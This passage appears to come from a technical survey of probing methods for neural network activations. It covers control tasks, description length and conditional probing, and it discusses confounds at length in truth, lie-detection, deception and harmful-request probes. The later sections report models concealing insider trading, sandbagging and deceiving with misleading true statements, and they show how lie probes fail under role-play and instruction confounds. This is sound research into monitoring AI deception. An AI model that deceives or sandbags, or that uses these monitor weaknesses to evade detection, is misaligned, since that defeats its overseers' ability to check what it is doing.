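| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probes gain 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy, so most of the extra capacity was unnecessary. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

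In an invented example, two probes decide whether a word is a noun, and half of the words are. The test set has 1,000 words, 900 of which also occur in the training data. In the control task, a coin flip decides each word's label, so a probe that memorised all the training labels would get the 900 familiar words right and, on average, half of the 100 new ones, for an accuracy of 95%.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
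|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.8 | 56.0 | 31.8 |
| Multilayer | 88.4 | 93.0 | −4.6 |

The multilayer probe can memorise an arbitrary label for almost every familiar word, so it may have reached 88.4% by memorising which words are usually nouns. The linear probe could not have done this nearly as well, so its 87.8% is better evidence about the activations. However, selectivity only measures how much a probe can memorise, so the multilayer probe may still have found the same regularity as the linear one. Testing it on the 100 new words helps to show which it did, because it has no memorised labels for them. If it gets 85 of them right, it has learned something general, and if it gets about 50, it has mostly memorised.

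Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Part-of-speech probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, rather than because that layer represents part of speech better.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. For sentence properties, he recommends the control datasets of Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, which help test whether the network uses the property.

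### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They argue that the natural goal of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average log loss on new data, H_q(T | R), estimates a quantity that is never smaller. This gives a lower bound:

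I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A more accurate probe gives a bound closer to the true value, so a researcher should always choose the most accurate probe available. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the network.

The argument then turns against probing itself. By the data processing inequality, activations computed from a text S cannot contain more information about T than S does. They also contain no less, provided that different texts always produce different activations, because one could then in principle recover the text from them. For BERT,

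I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S),

so all the terms are equal. A perfect probe would therefore report how much the text reveals about the property, and would give the same answer for every network that keeps texts distinct, including most untrained ones.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information, because they determine which word is present. Yet the estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. The researchers attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. Real probes therefore measure something that differs between representations, and Pimentel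 and colleagues conclude that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

### Ease of extraction

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but deny that probing should measure mutual information. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, yet only the decrypted version is useful to someone without the key. Like Alain and Bengio, they value a network's activations for making a property easier to read.

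Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already defined a suitable quantity. It limits the reader to a chosen family V of functions, such as all linear probes:

H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) that any f in V can achieve,

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

Here f(T | R) is the probability that the probe f gives to the correct label, and H_V(T) is the lowest average without access to R. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can rise as a network processes its input. It also depends on the choice of probe, so claims about it need to specify the probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead limits the amount of data available to the reader, and its measure can also rise with processing.

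### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its thought experiment, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier it is to predict the labels from the activations, the shorter her message can be.

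Their online code works in blocks. With K possible labels, Alice sends the first t_1 labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all n labels. If the blocks end at labels t_1, t_2, …, t_S = n, the total length is

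L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_(t_i+1), …, y_(t_(i+1)) | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels and the y's are the labels in the next block.

For example, suppose Alice has 1,000 labels of two kinds. The first 100 take one bit each to send. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 every time, the next 100 take 0.32 bits each, or 32 in total. If the retrained probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the last 800 take about 59 bits, and the whole message takes 191 bits. A probe that still gave each kind of label a probability of 0.5 after 100 examples but reached the same 0.95 after 200 would need 259 bits. Its final accuracy would be the same, but the longer message would show that it learned more slowly.

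Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large multilayer probe. Each cell gives the result for the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Accuracy on these vectors ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment on ELMo's first layer, random weights lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code from 192,000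 bits to 294,000. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method, with an online code that updates the probe after every ten examples.

Measuring description length still requires choosing a type of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Alice and Bob must agree on one before they start, and a different choice can give a different length.

### Conditional probing

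Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information that the network adds. Suppose 90 of 100 words are always nouns or always verbs, and the other 10 can be either. A probe on word vectors gets the 90 right and guesses half of the other 10 correctly, scoring 95. Now suppose the network's activations identify the part of speech of the 10 ambiguous words but contain no usable information about the other 90. A probe on these activations alone gets the 10 right and guesses half of the 90 correctly, scoring 55. Subtraction gives −40, even though the activations contain the information that the word vectors lack.

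Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both. With B for the baseline vector and R for the activation, conditional probing computes

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance and 0 is a vector of zeros in place of the activation. In the example this is 100 − 95 = 5, assuming a probe that can combine the two sources.

In real networks, conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information declines less with depth than ordinary subtraction indicated. Subtraction gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits of linearly usable information beyond the word vectors, and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop came from losing information that the word vectors already had. In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For sentiment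 and for the names of people and places, conditioning on the word vectors did not change the pattern.

### Simple and powerful probes

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Those who favour simple probes point out that a powerful one can learn the task by itself, and that a simple relationship between activations and a property reveals how the network organises information. A later layer could also easily use such a relationship, although finding one does not show that the layer uses it.

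Defenders of powerful probes reply that training rarely rewards a network for making information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect it. They also question the penalty on memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues note that people must memorise words to know a language, and that a control task, unlike real language, allows "love" to be a noun or a verb but never both. The best possible solution to a control task would be a lookup table of each word's tag.

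Hewitt and Liang found that their multilayer probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and so made a distinction that was not in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the multilayer probe was more accurate overall, so a researcher who relied on the linear probe would be misled more often. However, Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with simpler representations are almost equivalent as ways of choosing a probe.

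One compromise is to report a range of probes. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy against complexity and keeps each probe that no other beats on both measures. The paper shows that simplicity alone is a bad guide. The simplest probes predict part of speech best from one-hot vectors, which encode only a word's identity, because that identity is so useful for this task. Looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels already gives 86% accuracy in English, so the task is too easy to separate the representations. When the task was to recover whole syntax trees in English, BERT scored 0.57 on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity, against 0.40 for word vectors.

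The right probe therefore depends partly on the claim. A linear probe suits the claim that a property is linearly readable, but researchers need the strongest probe available to support the claim that no reasonable method could recover the property. They still disagree about which claim is more informative about a network, and they have no agreed measure of a probe's complexity to settle the question.

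### Probes and text classifiers on misleading queries

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the use of text-only baselines in *Structured but Silent*. They tested whether a language model's activations reveal what a user's query requires before the model starts to answer. They labelled each query by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. For each label, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 1,600 queries, using activations at the last token of the prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

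For comparison, they trained three text classifiers on the same queries. One used TF-IDF on words and word pairs (a "bag of words"), another added short sequences of characters (n-grams), and the third used vectors from E5, a separate neural network that represents whole sentences. For a second test, they had GPT-5 write queries with misleading wording, screened them with another language model, and kept 220. In one, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the query needs live data, but the answer is in the query. The table gives the percentage of queries for which all three labels were correct.

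| Method | Main test (920 queries) | Misleading queries (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Bag of words | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| N-grams | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |

On the main test, the probe beat the best text classifier by only 8 points, so most of the answer can be predicted from ordinary wording. The gap widened to 22 points on misleading queries, and the other three models gave similar results. This is good evidence that the activations contain information beyond the cues that these text classifiers use. But the probe's score also fell by more than 33 points on these queries, so it too was sensitive to surface wording, though part of the drop may have occurred because the misleading queries were harder.

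Choo and colleagues also asked the models to label the main test queries themselves. Llama got all three labels right for 68.0% of the queries, compared with 94.0% for the probe. The comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from 1,600 labelled queries and the prompt contained four. The researchers acknowledge that a different prompt or more training might close the gap, and that they did not test whether the models use this information when they choose tools.

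### What a failed probe shows

Early probing papers often took low accuracy to mean that a property was absent from the activations, or at least not there in a useful form. In most cases, the data-processing argument rules out that the property is absent, because if different texts produce different activations, any property that the text determines can in principle be recovered from the activations. A linear probe can still miss the property when the representation is highly non-linear, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes.

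A failed probe shows only that one type of probe, trained on a particular dataset, could not extract the property from the chosen layer and position. If linear probes fail at every layer and position despite plenty of data, that is good evidence against the claim that the network represents the property linearly. The evidence is much weaker if the researcher tried only one token position, since Dimofte and colleagues found that the same property could be far easier to decode at some tokens than at others.

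Two further checks make a negative result more convincing. The first is to train a multilayer probe. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, the information is present but less accessible. The second is to use the same procedure to decode another property known to be in the activations. If this works, the negative result is less likely to come from a mistake in collecting the activations or from too little training data. Activations that score no higher than a word-vector baseline may still contain information that the word vectors lack.

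## Checking that the probe reads the intended concept and not something correlated with it

A probe can beat every baseline by reading information that is in the activations, yet read a different property from the labeled one. This happens when the training data contain a confound. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to every true statement in a dataset and a low probability to every false one. A probe that reads likelihood and a probe that reads truth will both classify every statement correctly. Held-out examples from the same dataset cannot distinguish the two probes, because likelihood is correlated with truth there as well.

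Lie-detection probes are especially prone to reading a correlated feature instead of dishonesty. Researchers usually collect lies by instructing a language model to be dishonest or giving it a reason to deceive, so the lies and the honest answers differ in their prompts as well as in their truthfulness.

In a hypothetical example, a layer computes two numbers for each answer. The first is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the answer follows the user's instructions and −2 if it breaks them. In the training data, every true answer follows the instructions and every false one breaks them. The class averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so a mass-mean probe's direction is their difference, θ = (2, 4).

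| Answer | In the training data? | Activation h | Score θ·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, follows instructions | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 |
| False, breaks instructions | Yes | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| True, breaks instructions | No | (1, −2) | −6 |
| False, follows instructions | No | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe's AUROC is 1 on the first two kinds of answer and 0 on the last two, because instructions move the activations twice as far as truth does. On an even mixture of all four kinds, the AUROC is 0.75, which could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre truth probe. A test set in which the confound is negatively correlated with the property therefore exposes the problem more clearly than one in which the two are uncorrelated.

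### Early warnings from truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that probes could distinguish true statements from false ones even on topics missing from the probes' training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's language model LLaMA-30B. They trained the probes on six datasets and tested them on a seventh, and the last-layer probes reached between 72% and 97% accuracy.

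They then negated statements from two of the datasets, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy on scientific facts fell from 83% to 41%. A probe that ignored negation would classify each negated statement the same way as its original and score about 17%, so these probes seem to have responded to negation without handling it correctly. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53%.

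Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. Testing on a new topic had not revealed this, because the correlation held in all the original datasets, which contained few negations.

### Probes trained without labels

Some researchers hoped to find a model's knowledge without any labels, by looking for a feature that behaves as knowledge should. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It rescales the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, to remove the difference that the last word makes. It then fits a probe p that minimises, over all pairs,

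[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving both texts a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss does not distinguish knowledge from other features. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The proof does not show that training will find these probes, or that a linear probe can express them. Which probe training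 finds depends on factors such as the prompt and the probe's starting weights.

Their experiments show that it can go wrong in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, and collected activations from the language model Chinchilla-70B. They tried CCS along with two standard methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. All three methods separated positive from negative reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means detected the random word instead, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights.

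A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, which was also chosen at random. The methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly still predicted the correct answer.

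It is also hard to tell what such a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the first Alice experiment may not track Alice's opinion, but only whether the sentiment word in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout, so labels help, but they identify the intended feature only if they separate it from the alternatives.

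### Lie probes and role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of this kind. It examines whether lie probes flag a falsehood when the model is playing a character who believes it. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and the test includes only questions that the assistant answers correctly.

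Their dataset covers 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a medieval physician. For each of 1,486 questions, they collected one answer from the ordinary assistant and one from a persona. They did this with each of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B), for a total of 8,916 answers. For example, one question is whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The assistant answers that the landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist answers that it was fake. The first author checked the answers by hand.

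In this form, the data are confounded because every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and every false answer follows a persona's. A probe could score perfectly by detecting which system prompt preceded the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the persona's system prompt, a design they call shared-persona prefill. The two texts are then identical up to the answer, so the prompt cannot explain a difference in score.

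The design also reverses the correlations of truth with likelihood and with following instructions. In the original data, the true answer was the more likely of the two in 83% of pairs on average. After the persona's prompt, the true answer is generally less likely and goes against the instruction to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets to study these possible confounds separately.

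- **Likelihood (200 answers).** The model sees a long series of quiz rounds in which a scoring rule rewards false answers. By the last round, it assigns a higher probability to the false answer in every pair.
- **Persona belief (200 answers).** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with that belief.
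- **Instruction compliance (400 answers).** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. For "What is 7+6?", the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

They ran eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

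| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, with labels | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Similar data, direction found with PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
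| Stories in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an instructed truth or lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
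| Repaired training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe that fell from 0.862 to 0.438 shows how training data cause the problem. In its training data, the same true scientific facts follow two opposite instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. Neither class contains false statements, so the probe could only learn to distinguish the instructions. It therefore has almost no signal to use when both answers follow the same prompt.

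Unusual text alone does not explain why the probes fail under shared-persona prefill, which gives the model answers it would not have chosen. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead. One of the two answers is still out of place there, but likelihood and compliance agree with truth again. The same probe recovered to 0.819, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

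On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranks answers backwards on the original prompts and on the persona-belief test, so this score is not a success. The pattern is partly specific to Llama. Two of the nine earlier probes scored above 0.5 for compliance on Gemma 3, and five on Gemma 4.

A probe that fails one test can still pass another. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.901 on the shared-persona test but 0.032 on the compliance test, even though the true answer goes against the system prompt in both. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may affect the activations differently.

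### Repairing the training data

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data designed to break these correlations. They started with the training data for the chat version of the truth probe, which contain true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, in affirmative and negated form. They added another topic, chemical element symbols, and a third format, in which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest and "No" a lie, although "No" gets more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

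In the invented example above, this means adding the last two rows of the table to the training data. To classify all four rows correctly, a linear probe must weight the first number more than twice as heavily as the second, so it can no longer rely mainly on instructions.

The repaired probe reached 0.976 on Llama with a shared persona, compared with 0.885 for the chat probe it was based on. The added format appears to have caused the improvement, since a version without the element symbols did equally well. The persona result is stronger evidence than the perfect scores on the three confound tests, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounds but included no personas in it.

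The repair worked better in some cases than in others. On Gemma 3, the probe averaged 0.900 with a shared persona, compared with 0.934 for the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt. Fictional characters were the hardest, with a low of 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one. They tested only single exchanges and models with at most 70 billion parameters.

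Passing a set of confound tests rules out only the confounds in that set, and there are probably others that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests, but only 0.171 with a shared persona. Passing these tests also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* by removing features that feed a truth probe.

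Prompts produced all the lies in these tests, and lies with other origins may look different. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. All the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies, though the paper's new "Did you lie?" probe kept the most signal among them. Only a language model that read the written reasoning stayed accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

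Even a perfect truth probe can also miss deception, because deception does not require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### Moving a probe to a successor model

Probes for harmful requests have a similar confound, because harmful requests often contain alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share these words. One pair is about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

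The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after its model is replaced. For each of four base models, Tsatsos applied the probe unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on reasoning written by R1, a stronger DeepSeek model. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and the change on the successors ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

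This is surprising because the activations had changed substantially, with the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotating by 17° to 35°. If each class formed a round Gaussian cloud and rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss, a transferred probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that the successor's own probe achieves, or 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%, more than cos θ in all four cases. Part of the rotation may have come from movement at right angles to the probe's weights, which does not change a linear probe's score.

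Stable accuracy shows that a probe reads much the same thing in both models, but that may not be the intended concept. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes benign requests that sound harmful. On their own base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They caught 59% to 81% of the toxic requests. When moved to the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the benign requests that sound harmful.

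The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 AUROC on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some errors may be disputable. Even so, the probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

Thresholds also transferred badly. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. AUROC computed within each dataset does not show this, because it does not compare scores across datasets.

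### Moving from short to long inputs

A probe can also fail on new data without any confound. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them on short prompts, then hid similar requests among large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
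|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |

Averaging explains the first result. Suppose each token of a 100-token request raises the score by 10. In a 200-token prompt, the request raises the average by 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it raises the average by about 0.001, which is far too little to notice.

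The third probe computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and reports the highest one, so longer surrounding text no longer dilutes the request. However, a longer prompt also gives benign text more chances to score highly. This problem can be serious, as with the fourth probe, which relies on single tokens and flags almost half of the long benign prompts.

### Choosing which directions a probe may use

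If confounds occupy different directions from the intended property, a researcher could keep the probe from using those directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained the probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on other datasets, including reports in which a model conceals insider trading and tasks on which it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

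An ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then used PCA to find the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most. From these they built a subset by adding, one at a time, whichever direction most improved the result on the target dataset. With about 15 directions, the probe reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. This shows that good directions existed, but the search used labels from the target dataset, which someone facing an unknown kind of deception would not have.

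To avoid needing those labels, they had a language model describe each direction using the training examples at its two extremes and judge whether the contrast would generalise. Using the 19 highest-rated directions raised AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily tended not to transfer.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They applied PCA to the characters' average activations and trained probes on only the first three directions. On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this improved transfer between most pairs of different datasets, but sometimes reduced performance when the training and test data came from the same dataset.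 The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

These probes may also have gained a confound, because directions that separate characters might show which character the model is playing rather than whether a particular answer is deceptive. None of the ten datasets was designed to distinguish the two the way shared-persona prefill does.

### A case of good transfer

Probes sometimes transfer well to very different data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad response could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training texts, while the six test datasets included medical notes and conversations about mental health. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91.

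To avoid confounds, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write requests for each in a range of tones, styles and languages, because its first attempts relied too much on particular words. They also trained a text-only classifier and removed examples that it could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Stakes may also be easier to probe for than lying, because the stakes of a conversation are usually apparent from its text, whereas whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model would otherwise say.

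Some word confounds remained. The probe gave a high score to a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and a low score after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the scores of serious cases. Despite a high AUROC, performance was also weak at strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

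The test may also have somewhat overstated the probe's performance, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers dropped cases it labelled ambiguous. The probe could have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than whether the stakes were high, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved the results.

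### Building a confound test

These studies suggest the following procedure.

1. **List what else differs between the classes.** Useful candidates are the system prompt, length, topic, wording, likelihood and obedience to instructions. Measure each one where possible, as von Klinski and colleagues did when they compared the probabilities of true and false answers.
2. **Build cases in which the property and the candidate disagree.** For a lie probe and obedience, these are true answers that break an instruction and false answers that follow it. Keep the preceding text identical within each pair, so that it cannot reveal the label.
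3. **Check the cases.** Confirm that the correlation is really reversed, and that the labels still hold. A lie test needs questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie.
4. **Run the probe without retraining it.** An AUROC near 1 means that this confound does not explain the probe's success. A score near 0 suggests that the probe mostly reads the confound, or something that goes along with it. A score near 0.5 could mean that the two cancel out or that the probe reads neither.
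5. **Add a control for unusual text.** Restore the original correlation but keep the artificial format. If the probe still fails, the format may be to blame.
6. **Test on other forms of the property.** *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does this with personas, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores lie probes on up to three types of lie missing from their training data. This can reveal confounds that were not on the list.
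7. **Repair the training data and test on something new.** Add reversed cases to the training set, but use different topics and formats for the next test. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the probe has learned the repair.
8. **Set the threshold on data from the intended setting.** Include benign cases that resemble the target, such as harmless requests with alarming words, and report how many of them the probe flags.

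## Testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds

A probe can pass all of these checks and still find information that doesn't affect the network's output. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations, run the rest of the network on them, and see whether the output changes.

### Networks encode properties they do not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept 69,652 of the roughly 393,000 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, those in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison,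 they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the full dataset.

They then probed all the networks for the property. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, on a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Varies in the network's training data | Never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
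| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carry the property differ between their training and test data. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense varied.

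The constant datasets were not perfectly constant, because the rules used to select the sentences agreed with the standard labels only 88% to 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b start with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, so a network with spare capacity may keep information the task doesn't require.

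### Erasure by repeated projection

If a network uses a property, erasing it from the activations should change the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test using iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's weights, so that this probe can no longer tell the classes apart.
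3. Train a new probe on the results. If it finds the property along another direction, subtract that direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Run the rest of the network on the erased activations and compare its output with the original.

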